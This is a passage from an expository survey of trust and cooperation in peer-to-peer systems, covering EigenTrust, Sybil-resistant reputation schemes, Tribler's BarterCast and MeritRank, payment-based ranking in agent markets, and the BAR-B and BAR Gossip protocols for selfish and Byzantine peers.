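|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.360 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.283 | 0.238 |
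| Final | 0.490 | 0.294 | 0.216 |

In step 2, for example, A receives half of B's 0.6 and all of C's 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Multiplying this by 0.8 and adding the fixed 0.2 gives 0.6.

Two colluding peers, D and E, now join the network and give each other their whole weight. Their scores stay at zero as long as no honest peer rates them, because no trust can reach them from A. If D sends C two good files, C then gives 0.8 of its weight to A and 0.2 to D. If *a* were 0, a fifth of C's trust would pass to the pair at every step and never return, until D and E held all the trust in the network. With *a* at 0.2, the scores settle at 0.418 for A, 0.251 for B, 0.184 for C, 0.082 for D and 0.065 for E.

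So the pair holds about 15 per cent of all trust in return for two good files, although E has never sent anyone a file. If D had rated nobody, its weight would have gone back to A, and D would have held only 3 per cent. Lowering *a* to 0.1 would raise the pair's share to 30 per cent. A higher *a* reduces what colluders gain, but makes the scores depend more on who chose the pre-trusted peers and whether they chose well. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted peer must belong to a malicious group.

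A peer that calculated its own score could falsify it, so EigenTrust gives each peer several "score managers", which are other peers chosen by hashing its identifier. They calculate the score separately, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. This makes the calculation harder to falsify, but it still depends on whatever ratings the peers submit.

### EigenTrust under simulated attack

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm on small simulated networks, most of them with 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted ones and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected peers and answered far more queries than others did. Even good peers sent a bad file 5 per cent of the time by mistake. The paper describes six kinds of attack:

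| Threat model | What the malicious peers do | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| A | Send only fake files and rate other senders of fakes highly | About 10% of downloads are fake |
| B | Send only fake files and form a ring in which each praises the next | About 10% of downloads are fake when 40% of peers are malicious, against 87% without EigenTrust |
| C | Form the same ring but send some real files | At worst, 28% of downloads are fake |
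| D | Split into "spies" that send only real files and partners that send fakes, with the spies praising the partners | About 400 real uploads buy 5,000 fake downloads |
| E | Replace an identity with a new one after each fake file | Not simulated |
| F | Send a virus once in 100 requests and real files otherwise | Not simulated; EigenTrust does not address it |

The ring achieved almost nothing because it had no trust from honest raters. The most effective attacks first earned real praise, as D did by sending files to C. Under threat model C, attackers had to provide more than 1,000 real uploads to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, so the spies look more than twice as efficient. But 40 of the 103 peers in the spy experiment were malicious, compared with 20 of 73 in the other, so some of that difference may come from having more malicious peers rather than from their strategy.

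Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust works even when up to 70 per cent of peers belong to a malicious group. This is true only if the score managers calculate honestly, which the simulations assumed. They acknowledge that a group with over 40 per cent of the network could start to sway the majority votes.

When every peer downloaded from the most trusted supplier available, one supplier ended up serving nearly every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had peers choose suppliers at random, in proportion to their trust scores, and reserved a 10 per cent chance of selection for suppliers with no trust so that newcomers could prove themselves. In threat model E, an attacker with thousands of fresh identities can take nearly all of that 10 per cent, which also prevents honest newcomers from earning trust. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making new identities harder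 to create, for instance by requiring each user to solve a puzzle that computers can't.

### What honest newcomers pay

Rationing service to newcomers is unfair to the honest ones, and *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) works out how much of this unfairness is unavoidable. In its model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

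If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost nobody has a reason to cheat. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one accidental defection would end all cooperation.

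A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they want to become veterans. When α is 0.1, so the average player stays for ten rounds, veterans must cheat in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers to make whitewashing unprofitable. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, a joint loss of 1. Across the population, the loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, or about 5 per cent here. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better.

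Some online communities already made newcomers take the risk in a trade. Sellers on eBay would wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of *Magic* playing cards expected the person without a reputation to send first. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) proposed a policy under which a peer helps strangers about as readily as recent strangers have helped in return. Newcomers get help easily while whitewashing (rejoining under a new identity to escape a bad record) is rare, but a wave of it makes peers less willing to help anyone who joins at that time.

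Entry fees would let veterans trust newcomers from the start, but a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat may keep poorer people out. Friedman and Resnick preferred an authority that issues each person a single pseudonym for each community. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the authority can certify a pseudonym without seeing it, so it knows who has a pseudonym but not what it is. Some such authority seems hard to avoid, since Douceur showed that preventing Sybil attacks without one requires unrealistic assumptions about people's resources and coordination, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes.

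All these calculations assume that everyone can see an accurate record of who cheated whom. In most peer-to-peer systems, such a record can only come from the peers themselves.

### False praise, false blame and silence

The example of D and E showed the effect of false praise. False blame has less effect, because EigenTrust counts a negative local score as zero. If a peer complains about another it has never dealt with, nothing changes, because its score for that peer was already zero. The drawback is that EigenTrust can't distinguish a supplier that cheated a peer from one the peer has never met.

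Systems that do count negative reports have to limit the damage from false ones. *Flow-based reputation* (2012), which describes a different scoring method, simulated an attacker using many identities to lower a target's score. In one experiment, the target, a pre-trusted user, kept about 40 per cent of its reputation even when there were as many false identities as original users.

Withheld reports are harder to deal with. In the three-peer example, suppose B doesn't report its good experience with C. All of B's weight then goes to A, which passes most of it back to B. C's trust falls from 0.216 to 0.111, while B's rises from 0.294 to 0.333. The score managers have no reason to suspect that B withheld a report, since B might never have downloaded from C. Without a signed receipt from B, C can't prove that it sent the files.

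Victims have other reasons to stay silent. According to Friedman and Resnick, eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, apparently because users feared retaliation. One buyer whose purchase had gone wrong received a cheque for more than he had paid, along with a request not to post a negative comment.

Reporting also takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets where AI agents buy online services, notes that optional public rating schemes had collected fewer than 4,000 ratings in total. Where peers keep accounts of work done, an honest report can directly harm the peer that makes it. If B reports that C uploaded a gigabyte to it, B also admits that it downloaded a gigabyte.

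### Which rankings can withstand false identities

In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is safe from Sybil attacks, except useless ones such as a function that ranks all peers equally. A function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the peers' names, so no peer has a special position.

The proof starts with any network in which some peer W ranks above the attacker. The attacker creates enough false identities to copy the whole network, including all the ratings. Because the function is symmetric, it must give W and its counterpart in the copy the same score, so one of the attacker's identities ranks level with W. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides that presents these results, adds that the theorem holds even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

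A ranking can fall outside the theorem by starting from specific peers, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted peers. Other systems calculate a separate set of scores from each peer's point of view. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls this kind of full personalization necessary for resisting Sybil attacks completely.

Maximum flow is a common way to do this. It treats each trust rating as a pipe whose capacity is the size of the rating, and a peer's score is the most that could flow to it from the judging peer. An attacker can connect any number of false identities with large pipes, but everything that reaches them must first pass through the pipes from honest peers to the attacker, so no false identity can score higher than the attacker could alone.

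Even so, a peer can overtake a rival by withholding a rating. Suppose a judge gives V a rating of 5 and W a rating of 4, and V gives W a rating of 3. W's maximum flow is 7, and V's is 5. If V withholds its rating, W drops to 4 and V is ahead. Loiseau lists maximum flow as protecting scores but not ranks. (Stannat and colleagues, whose work on Tribler comes up below, say it protects both.) PathRank, which ranks peers by the length of the shortest path from the judge, protects both. If W's shortest path runs through V, V is closer to the judge and already ranks higher, so it gains no places by breaking the path. However, PathRank ignores most of the available ratings.

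*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits the damage each malicious user can do, rather than their effect on the ranking. Under its protocol, the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user, even in a game where players can hardly tell whether somebody did them a favour. But the limit applies to each user separately, so an attacker with a thousand identities may count as a thousand users.

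### Tribler: keeping accounts without an accountant

Tribler, a file-sharing program developed at Delft University of Technology, put some of these ideas into practice. In its BarterCast system, peers exchanged records of how much they had uploaded to and downloaded from one another. Each peer combined its own records with those it received into a graph of who had uploaded how much to whom, then used maximum flow on that graph to judge the other peers.

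Suppose A has received 100 MB from B and nothing from X, and X claims to have uploaded 10 GB to B. A credits X with at most 100 MB, because that is all B has uploaded to A. If X claims to have uploaded only to false identities, and these have never uploaded anything to A or to anyone A has dealt with, A credits X with nothing.

Maps of this kind are useful only if most pairs of peers know someone in common, and they often seem to. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, cite measurements by Piatek and colleagues, who found that most pairs of users in file-sharing networks are linked through a single intermediary.

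Seuken and Parkes studied how well any such system could work. In their model, peers do work for one another in private and may report it to a central server, which cannot verify the reports. Their Drop-Edge mechanism ignores reports from the peers currently asking for service, so no peer can improve its chances of being served by lying. For each of these candidates, it calculates the maximum flow of work from the candidate to the peer choosing whom to serve, and subtracts the maximum flow in the other direction.

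Drop-Edge is still open to Sybil attacks. Suppose J does 10 units of work for I, then reports that three other peers, all false identities J created, have each done 10 units for J. Each identity has a score of 10 with I and can receive about 10 units of work before its score reaches zero, so J gets about 30 units in return for 10. With more identities, J could get as much work as it liked.

Seuken and Parkes proved that Drop-Edge shares this flaw with every mechanism that ignores names, disregards peers that have done and received no work, gives peers no reason to misreport, and lets one trusted peer vouch for any number of others. The argument again relies on swapping names. If J's true report about an honest stranger would get that stranger served, a false report about a Sybil must get the Sybil served too, because peer I cannot tell the stranger from the Sybil.

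They then looked at what a designer could gain by giving something up:

| Mechanism | Can J vouch for others? | Is honest reporting safe for J? | What can J gain with Sybils? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Yes, without limit | Yes | Unlimited work |
| Variant 1 | Yes, until its credit runs out | Yes | A limited amount |
| Variant 2 | Yes, at its own expense | No | Nothing |
| Same score for everyone | No | Yes | Nothing |

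In Variant 1, whenever peer I serves somebody on the strength of J's report, J loses some of its power to vouch for others but keeps its own claim to service. J can therefore gain a limited number of units for its Sybils on top of what it has already earned. Variant 2 prevents this by taking the unit from J's own credit. Sybils then gain J nothing, but J also loses credit if it truthfully reports that K worked for it and I serves K as a result. J does better to say nothing, which leaves K without credit for its work. Seuken and Parkes proved that, under their assumptions, no mechanism can make honest reporting safe, allow even limited vouching and protect completely against Sybils all at once.

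They contrast this with credit networks, in which a peer that vouches for another promises to cover its debts. A peer gains nothing by vouching for its own Sybils, since it would have to pay for whatever they took. But such networks need people who already trust each other enough to make that promise.

### From BarterCast to MeritRank

Later work on Tribler tried to improve both the records and the scores. In its TrustChain ledger, both parties are supposed to sign a record of each transfer, and each record in a peer's chain contains a hash of the previous one. If a peer shows different versions of its chain to different peers, the contradictory signed records prove its misbehaviour. But two colluding identities can sign a record of a transfer that never took place. A peer can also refuse to sign after receiving its data, and the uploader can then accuse it but cannot prove that the transfer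 happened.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, leave the honesty of records to tools like TrustChain and concentrate on the scores. They found an error in Seuken and Parkes's 2011 impossibility theorem and proved a corrected version. The earlier proof treated the attack as requiring no work, although the attacker had to do some to earn its first link to an honest peer. BarterCast fails under the corrected theorem because false identities that an attacker places side by side each get a full score, like J's three Sybils. A successor, NetFlow, also limits how much trust can pass through each peer, but Stannat and colleagues judge it poor at telling cooperators from free riders.

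Scores can instead come from a random walk that starts at the judging peer and repeatedly moves to a peer that has done work for the one it is visiting. A peer's score depends on how often the walk reaches it. Ten Sybils behind one attacker share the visits that one Sybil would have received. But ten honest peers who worked for the same peer must also share visits, so each gets less credit than it has earned.

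Random walks also have the weakness that D and E exploited. If an attacker and a single Sybil give each other very large ratings, they can keep the walk moving back and forth between them. Their scores can't exceed 1, but Stannat and colleagues point out that these scores may still let the pair obtain an unlimited amount of work.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse accept that some Sybil attacks will succeed, and try to limit what attackers gain. Their method, *MeritRank* (2022), reduces scores in three ways. Trust fades with distance from the judge, so a long chain of Sybils gains little. A peer loses reputation if only one link connects its part of the network to the judge, which is typical of a Sybil group. Old contributions also lose value over time, so a peer has to keep working. *Web3Recommend* (2023), which uses MeritRank for recommendations, states the intended guarantee that an attacker's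 profit divided by its cost stays below some constant, however many Sybils it adds.

The constant in that guarantee can be greater than 1, so an attacker could still get back several times what it put in, although it could no longer get unlimited service for a fixed amount of work. The penalties also affect honest peers, because a newcomer who has so far helped only one person depends on a single link, just as a Sybil does. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) notes that a naive version of the time penalty may favour new contributions over existing ones.

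Nasrulin and colleagues tested MeritRank on data from MakerDAO, an organization that runs a cryptocurrency, so their results are weak evidence about file sharing. Stokkink and colleagues identified a more basic problem with decentralized reputation. If everyone starts with no reputation and peers work only for those who have earned some, nobody can do the first piece of work. Real systems have to relax these rules, for example by giving some well-known identities credit at the start, much as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted peers.

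### Using payments as reports

Voluntary reports are unnecessary if the exchange leaves a record that is costly to fake. Ramji and colleagues tried this with payments that AI agents made through x402, a system for buying online services automatically. They collected records of 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

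Their Anduin system rates a provider that a buyer has never used by looking for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one the buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has spent $10 at a translation service. An attacker promoting his own service opens a false account and uses it to pay the translation service $4 and himself $1,000. In the maximum-flow version, the route from the buyer to the attacker's service can carry only as much as its smallest payment, which is $4. The attacker loses only transaction fees on the $1,000 but gains nothing extra from it, and he can't recover the $4 he paid to an honest business.

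By contrast, ranking providers by their number of customers or total sales offers almost no protection, because an attacker can repeatedly trade with himself. Ramji and colleagues cite an estimate that manipulating a median reputation of this kind costs $0.0027.

Maximum flow protects well but produces many ties, because no provider can score more than the buyer's total spending. Ramji and colleagues developed two looser versions. The version that predicted better ranked first the provider a buyer actually chose next for 23.6 per cent of buyers, against 3.7 per cent for a ranking by number of customers. Simulated attackers had to spend 20 per cent of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent under a standard recommendation method that counts customers in common.

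These percentages apply to small sums. The average buyer in the data spent about $37 over the five months, so 20 per cent is roughly $7. A payment to a popular provider also links the attacker to all of that provider's other customers, so the same few dollars may improve his rating with many buyers.

Payment records can also mislead because they show that a buyer paid, but not whether it received the service. Ramji and colleagues infer satisfaction from how recently, how often and how much a buyer paid, so a provider that takes the money and sends nothing still gains a link from the buyer. Cheated buyers presumably won't pay again, which keeps each of these links small, but their payment records look the same as those of buyers who needed the service only once.

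## BAR-B: a shared backup service with selfish and malicious members

Outsiders cannot check the complaints that a reputation system collects. BAR-B, a backup service that Aiyer and colleagues built to apply the BAR model, can settle one of the most common complaints, that a peer never answered. It does so by restricting membership and letting the whole group intervene when an exchange goes wrong.

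Aiyer and colleagues had in mind communities such as 30 co-workers, the 500 students of a dormitory, and 50 charities with refurbished computers. Each member offers some disk space and may use the same amount on other members' machines. To back up a file, the owner's software compresses it, splits it into chunks, encrypts them and sends each to a different member. The software adds redundancy so that the file can be rebuilt from, for example, any seven of ten chunks.

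The two halves of this exchange can be weeks apart. A member that has accepted a chunk could delete it the same evening to free up space, and the owner would normally find out only after its own disk failed.

### Who the members are

The trusted authority that admits members ties each one to a single cryptographic key. In a dormitory, the university's electronic ID system could do this. This rules out false identities, so BAR-B can assume a limit on the number of Byzantine members. That limit, *f*, is (*n* − 2)/3 in a group of *n*, so a group of 11 can have three. The other members may all be rational, with none of them altruistic.

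Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational members value the service far more than the bandwidth and storage they give up for it, and that they don't collude. Any that collude are counted towards the Byzantine limit. In their model, a rational member considering whether to depart from the protocol assumes that the group contains *f* Byzantine members and that they will do whatever hurts that member most.

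### Three layers

The bottom layer is a replicated state machine. Every member runs a copy of the same program, and the members agree on the order of its commands, so honest members' copies stay identical. Together, the copies do the job of an honest central server. A selfish member would have no reason to propose commands on another's behalf, so members take turns as the "sender", who may propose the next command.

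The middle layer assigns work to individual members. Without it, every member would store everything, so a 100 MB backup in a group of 100 would take up 10 GB. The top layer is the backup application, which defines the proper answers to each request and evicts members that provably misbehave.

The application turns as many faults as possible into faults of commission, which Aiyer and colleagues call "aggressive" behaviour. A member that stores a chunk signs a receipt for it. When the owner later presents the receipt, the storer may return the chunk, show that the 30-day storage period has expired, or show a newer signed request that replaced the chunk. Any other signed answer, combined with the receipt, proves misbehaviour. A member that refuses to store a chunk, claiming to be full, must present signed storage requests from others that add up to its quota.

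This method also catches one kind of withholding. After a disk failure, a member asks the others which of its chunks they hold. A storer could leave a chunk off its list and then delete the chunk, but it has to sign the list, and it doesn't know whether the owner's receipts survived. If the receipt for that chunk survived, the receipt and the signed list together expose the storer. The BitTorrent peers that hid pieces from their neighbours had signed nothing, so they couldn't be exposed this way.

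"Passive-aggressive" behaviour leaves no proof of this kind. A member may send nothing, or may choose the less helpful of two messages that the protocol permits. The lower layers deal with both.

### Refusing service to a silent peer

Each member keeps a queue for every other member. The queue contains messages to send and, between them, placeholders for the messages the member expects back. The member sends nothing behind a placeholder until the expected message arrives. In an example from Aiyer and colleagues, A asks B what 1 + 1 is, and B then has a question for A. If B never replies, A never answers B's question either.

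This is a form of tit-for-tat, but a lost message doesn't set off endless retaliation, because A waits for the missing message and resumes as soon as it arrives.

Getting lost messages resent is harder when peers are selfish. On an ordinary two-way internet connection, B's reply also confirms that A's question arrived, and each side resends its last message until it hears back. A selfish B could save bandwidth by leaving the resending to A, but if A does the same, one lost message halts the conversation. BAR-B therefore uses two one-way channels and makes the sender on each channel responsible for resending. Each confirmation contains a hash of the message, so B can't confirm a message it hasn't received.

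A sender needs answers from *n* − *f* − 1 other members to get its command accepted. In a group of 11 with *f* = 3, that means seven of the other ten. If three Byzantine members ignore the sender, it needs answers from all of the remaining seven, and losing touch with even one of them would block its command. A member that always expects the worst therefore sends every required message to everybody.

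After a week of silence, the waiting member gives up on the silent one and puts it on a "badlist", which it publishes when it next becomes the sender. Once *f* + 1 members have listed the same peer, everyone else shuns it too. A similar rule convicted most of the honest nodes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the network dropped messages. Retrying for a week makes such mistakes much less likely, but it also lets a silent member stay in the group for that week.

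### Making the permitted messages cost the same

Sometimes the protocol has to let a member choose. If a sender is slow, for instance, the others vote in a new leader to finish the job, and the leader asks each of them what the sender proposed. A member that received the command should pass it on, and one that didn't should report a timeout. The timeout report would naturally be much shorter, so a selfish member could save bandwidth by claiming that nothing had arrived, and nobody could prove otherwise.

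BAR-B removes the temptation by padding the timeout report to the length of the longest possible command. Aiyer and colleagues call this cost balancing and use it throughout. When a member reports which others are up to date, it sends one bit for every member instead of a list of names, so leaving somebody out doesn't shorten the report. Members must also regularly submit any proof of misbehaviour they have found, and a statement that they have found none is as long as a proof.

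Cost balancing needs no evidence about anybody's motives, but it does make honest members send meaningless data.

### Penance for late messages

A member can also gain by delaying its vote to replace a slow leader, because the leader may finish in the meantime and make the vote unnecessary. If many members do this, the group stalls.

Each member therefore notes, by its own clock, whose votes arrive unusually early or late. When it becomes the sender, it attaches these notes to its proposal. If the group accepts the proposal, each member named in the notes must send a "penance" message to everyone except the sender, and the others' queues block that member until it does. The message is long enough that sending it uses more resources than the member could expect to save by delaying. The sender does not receive these messages because handling them would use its resources, which might lead it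 not to report lateness.

A member can be given penance for a late vote without proof that the vote was late. An honest member with a poor connection does the same penance as a lazy one, and a malicious sender can name members that were on time. Aiyer and colleagues accept this because the punishment is small and the protocol limits how much needless work a Byzantine member can cause, but they would not evict anybody on such evidence.

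### Certifying that nobody answered

The middle layer goes further and produces evidence of silence. Suppose A wants its chunk back and B doesn't respond. A can submit its request to the replicated state machine, which acts as a witness:

1. Every member now has a copy of the request, including B, whose own machine runs one of the copies.
2. B must submit its signed answer in the same way, and the witness passes it to A.
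3. If the deadline passes without an answer, the members sign a statement saying so. A needs *f* + 1 signatures, or four in a group of 11, so at least one comes from an honest member.

Cheng and colleagues proved that nobody can settle such disputes over links that outsiders cannot see. BAR-B avoids this problem by moving the exchange to where other members can watch, so B cannot deny receiving the request and A cannot falsely claim that B failed to answer.

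The certificate shows only that no answer reached the group in time. It counts as proof of misbehaviour because BAR-B assumes that every honest member can answer within the deadline, which was a week in the prototype. A student who switches off her computer for a two-week holiday could be evicted even though she has cheated nobody.

Sending every backup through the whole group would be slow and create a lot of traffic, so members normally deal with each other directly. A first files a "vow", a short summary of its request, with the witness and then sends the full request straight to B. If B answers, A files a summary of the answer. If B doesn't, A sends the full request through the witness, where answering takes B more work than a direct reply would have. B can't count on A dropping the matter to save itself the trouble, because each member can have only a limited number of requests open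 (40 in the prototype), and the vow takes up one of those places until A files either the summary of the answer or the full request. For a 2 MB file, this shortcut reduced the time to store it by 40 per cent and the traffic by a factor of five.

The witness also makes members do work that benefits everybody but no member would do alone. Each member must regularly audit another by comparing that member's records of what it has stored and where with the records of *f* members chosen at random. A member that doesn't submit an audit result can lose service.

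Expulsion wouldn't deter members who could rejoin, but members whose disks fail need a way back in. BAR-B therefore gives each member a few spare identities, for example three at the start and one more every two years. A new identity inherits the old one's unfinished obligations, so whitewashing doesn't get a member out of any work. A member that runs out of identities can no longer recover lost data.

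### What the prototype achieved

The prototype's replicated state machine handled about 15 requests a second. With 11 machines on a fast local network, a member backed up 100 MB to the ten others in 219 seconds and retrieved it in 90. It could recover the data even if three of the ten failed. Rebuilding everything after a disk failure took just under six minutes. An audit of a system holding about 28 GB of backups produced 38 MB of traffic.

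These speeds are good enough for backups, which can run overnight. Larger groups are more of a problem because each decision takes longer. One decision took less than 60 milliseconds among five machines and 175 among 23, although it could cover a batch of commands. Aiyer and colleagues recommend splitting large systems into groups of 10 to 30 and leave connecting them to future work, so the system could not yet serve the dormitory of 500.

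The measurements also don't test selfish behavior, since the machines ran the researchers' own software and most of the tests involved no failures. Aiyer and colleagues instead use a proof to support their claim that selfish members will cooperate. They show that, for each message in the protocol, a rational member gains nothing by leaving it out, changing it, or sending it early or late, provided that all other rational members follow the protocol.

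### How a reliable broadcast fails when everyone saves a little

Older fault-tolerant protocols have no such proof, and *BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues, 2008) documented the first case in which this did harm. The paper studies terminating reliable broadcast, the central task in BAR-B's bottom layer. A leader sends a value to the group, and the non-Byzantine peers must either all accept the same value or all conclude that the leader is faulty. In the paper's version, the network delivers every message on time, and the peers repeat the task forever with rotating leaders.

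The classic solution, by Dolev and Strong, takes *f* + 1 rounds. The leader signs its value and sends it to everyone. Each peer that receives a new value adds its own signature and relays it to every peer that has not yet signed. After the last round, a peer that has seen exactly one value accepts it, and any other peer declares the leader faulty. The protocol tolerates *f* Byzantine peers and is optimal in the number of messages.

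A selfish peer can still avoid sending some of these messages. It only needs to ensure that *f* + 1 peers have the value, counting those it knows already have it. At least one of these peers is not Byzantine and will relay the value to the rest. In a group of 20 with *f* = 2, the selfish peer sends 2 relay messages instead of 18. Clement and colleagues prove that the broadcast still works if only one peer is lazy, so this peer loses nothing.

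Every other rational peer can make the same calculation. Suppose a group of five peers allows for two Byzantine members, X and Y, and the other three, P, Q and R, are all lazy.

- In round 1, the leader R sends its value to three peers, which happen to be P, X and Y.
- In round 2, P knows that R has the value, so it relays it to only two more, X and Y.
- In round 3, X and Y stay silent. Q has received nothing and declares R faulty, while P and R accept the value.

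The group now disagrees, which the protocol was supposed to prevent. X and Y caused this by staying silent, without forging anything. Q cannot tell what went wrong, because a peer with nothing to relay is also silent.

Clement and colleagues fix this with Just TRB, a protocol that makes it easy to notice when a peer stays silent. During each broadcast, every peer must send exactly two value messages to each of its "friends", using dummy messages if it has nothing to pass on. A peer that receives fewer than two shuns the sender forever.

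Shunning has a flaw of its own, because a peer might enjoy having fewer friends to write to. Just TRB therefore adds a penance. When a peer has fallen out with another, it becomes an "enemy" who leaves it out whenever the enemy leads a broadcast. Each time this happens, the peer owes a penance message to each of its remaining friends. The length of the penance depends on how many enemies the peer has. With five peers, the formula gives these costs, measured in ordinary messages:

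| Friends | Enemies | Cost of one penance message | Total cost over five broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.33 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 40 |

With three friends, for example, the peer sends each of them ten ordinary messages and one penance, equivalent to 13.33 messages per friend, or 40 in total. Falling out with some friends does not reduce this total. If the peer falls out with everybody, it sends nothing, but it no longer learns what the others broadcast. Following the protocol is an equilibrium if taking part is worth at least 40 messages more than dropping out in this way.

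Just TRB depends heavily on its assumption of a perfect network. Since peers never forgive, a single lost message would end cooperation between two honest peers. BAR-B's queues, which wait for the missing message, are much better suited to the real internet.

### Cooperation without guarantees against regret

Both proofs assume that rational peers expect Byzantine peers to act in the way that would hurt them most. A stronger standard would make cooperation the best choice whatever the Byzantine peers do, so that no peer would regret cooperating even after learning which peers were Byzantine. Game theorists call such an arrangement (*k*, *t*)-robust if no group of up to *k* peers can profit by deviating together, and if up to *t* Byzantine peers can neither change this nor harm anyone else.

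In *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* (2011), Wong, Levy and colleagues proved that no useful system can meet this standard if sending messages uses resources and peers cannot prove that they sent them. In any system that does something, some peer X must send the first message, say to Z. If Z is a Byzantine peer that never sends anything to anyone, X regrets having cooperated, because withholding the message would have saved resources and changed nothing else.

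Their technical report compares the problem to insuring a car against theft. The premium is wasted if nobody steals the car, so no decision about insurance is right in every possible future.

Partial knowledge about the Byzantine peers helps little. If the rational peers know who is Byzantine but not what those peers will do, a regret-free arrangement has to exclude the Byzantine peers completely. Even exclusion fails if a Byzantine peer might have rewarded a message with something worth more than the resources used to send it. If the rational peers know how the Byzantine ones will behave but not who they are, the original argument still applies whenever that behaviour includes crashing at the start. Regret-free arrangements exist for some problems, such as reconstructing a shared secret, but the proofs assume that peers care only about the outcome and not about the resources used to send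 messages.

Wong and colleagues propose "regret braving", in which peers instead do what is best given their expectations about Byzantine behaviour and accept that they may regret it. The protocol must still tolerate any Byzantine behaviour, expected or not. The expectations affect only the selfish peers' reasons for following the protocol.

In one illustrative game, each peer can send a message to every other peer in each round, and benefits if enough others send one to it. A peer stops sending messages to anyone who has failed to send it one, and stops sending them altogether once more than *t* others have failed to do so. If *t* Byzantine peers have already failed to send a message to the same peer, a single selfish omission can therefore bring down the whole system.

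In an example with ten peers, two of them possibly Byzantine, each peer needs messages from seven others and has a discount factor of 0.9. If peers expect the worst, then by the formulas cooperation is stable when the benefit per round is at least about 20 times the cost of a message. If up to three peers may collude, a benefit of 51 times the cost is enough. Colluders are harder to deter because they can spare one another unnecessary messages without fear of punishment.

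Peers that expect fewer failures need a much larger benefit. An omission is dangerous only when others have already failed, so these peers have less reason to avoid one. Suppose each peer believes that exactly two others are faulty and that each of these has a 10 per cent chance of crashing in any round. For peers acting alone, the condition that Wong and colleagues prove then requires a benefit of about 17,500 times the cost of a message. The true threshold may be far lower, because they did not try to find the lowest sufficient figure.

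BAR-B has the same weakness. In the group of 11, a member that was sure the group had no Byzantine members could stop sending to three of the other ten. It would still get the seven answers it needs, and it would appear on only three badlists, when expulsion takes four. Aiyer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that members find any added risk to the service unacceptable. That assumption is plausible for someone whose only copy of a thesis is in the system, but less so for someone who also pays for commercial storage.

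Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, bring together proponents of both standards. They accept that (*k*, *t*)-robustness may be unachievable when communication reduces a peer's utility, and consider worst-case reasoning good enough for many practical systems. They also warn that if Byzantine peers do something unexpected, the rational peers' strategy may be "painfully far from a best response". On practical grounds, they criticize BAR-B for having a fixed membership, wasting bandwidth on garbage data, and adapting poorly when conditions change.

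### Transfers between peers that meet only once

BAR-B's punishments for silence work only if members will need one another again. In *N-party BAR Transfer*, Vilaça, Leitão and colleagues consider volunteers in a large network who probably won't meet twice. *N* producers all hold the same data and must deliver it to *N* consumers, who have nothing to offer in return. The producers work for credit awarded by a trusted observer, such as a place on a public list of top contributors.

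The protocol requires *N* to be at least 2*f* + 1, where *f* is the maximum number of Byzantine peers on each side. Each producer sends the full data to *f* + 1 consumers and only a signed hash to the others. Every consumer then sends the observer a signed list of the hashes it received, with a blank for each producer that sent nothing valid. A producer earns credit if at least *N* − *f* consumers confirm its message. This rule tolerates up to *f* blanks for each producer, so the observer doesn't have to find out whether a blank means a silent producer or a lying consumer.

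With *N* = 5 and *f* = 2, a producer needs three confirmations. If it skips one honest consumer and two Byzantine consumers also don't confirm, it has only two confirmations and loses its credit. A producer that assumes the worst case therefore sends to everybody. But if all the consumers are honest, it can skip two of them and still get credit. If all five producers skip the same two, those consumers get nothing.

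## BAR Gossip: trading pieces of a live stream

A member of BAR-B can wait a week for an answer, but a viewer of live video needs each frame before it is due on screen. *BAR Gossip* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2006) presents a protocol for this much faster exchange. Its peers are the viewers of a live event, who pass pieces of the stream to one another so that the broadcaster doesn't have to send all of it to everyone. Some peers may be Byzantine, and all the others may be selfish.

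The protocol builds on gossip, a common way of spreading data through a large group. Each machine regularly contacts another at random, and each sends whatever the other lacks. No machine depends on a particular partner, so data keep spreading even when some machines crash. But a selfish peer can take data and send none. When Li and colleagues simulated ordinary gossip with such peers, the obedient peers did all the forwarding and received noticeably less of the stream once more than half of the group was selfish.

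BitTorrent's remedy doesn't work here, because gossip partners change every round and have no time to build a history of cooperation with each other. Li and colleagues also distrusted long-term reputations, since a malicious peer could behave well until others relied on it and then attack. They tried instead to make each exchange worth completing regardless of any future dealings between the partners.

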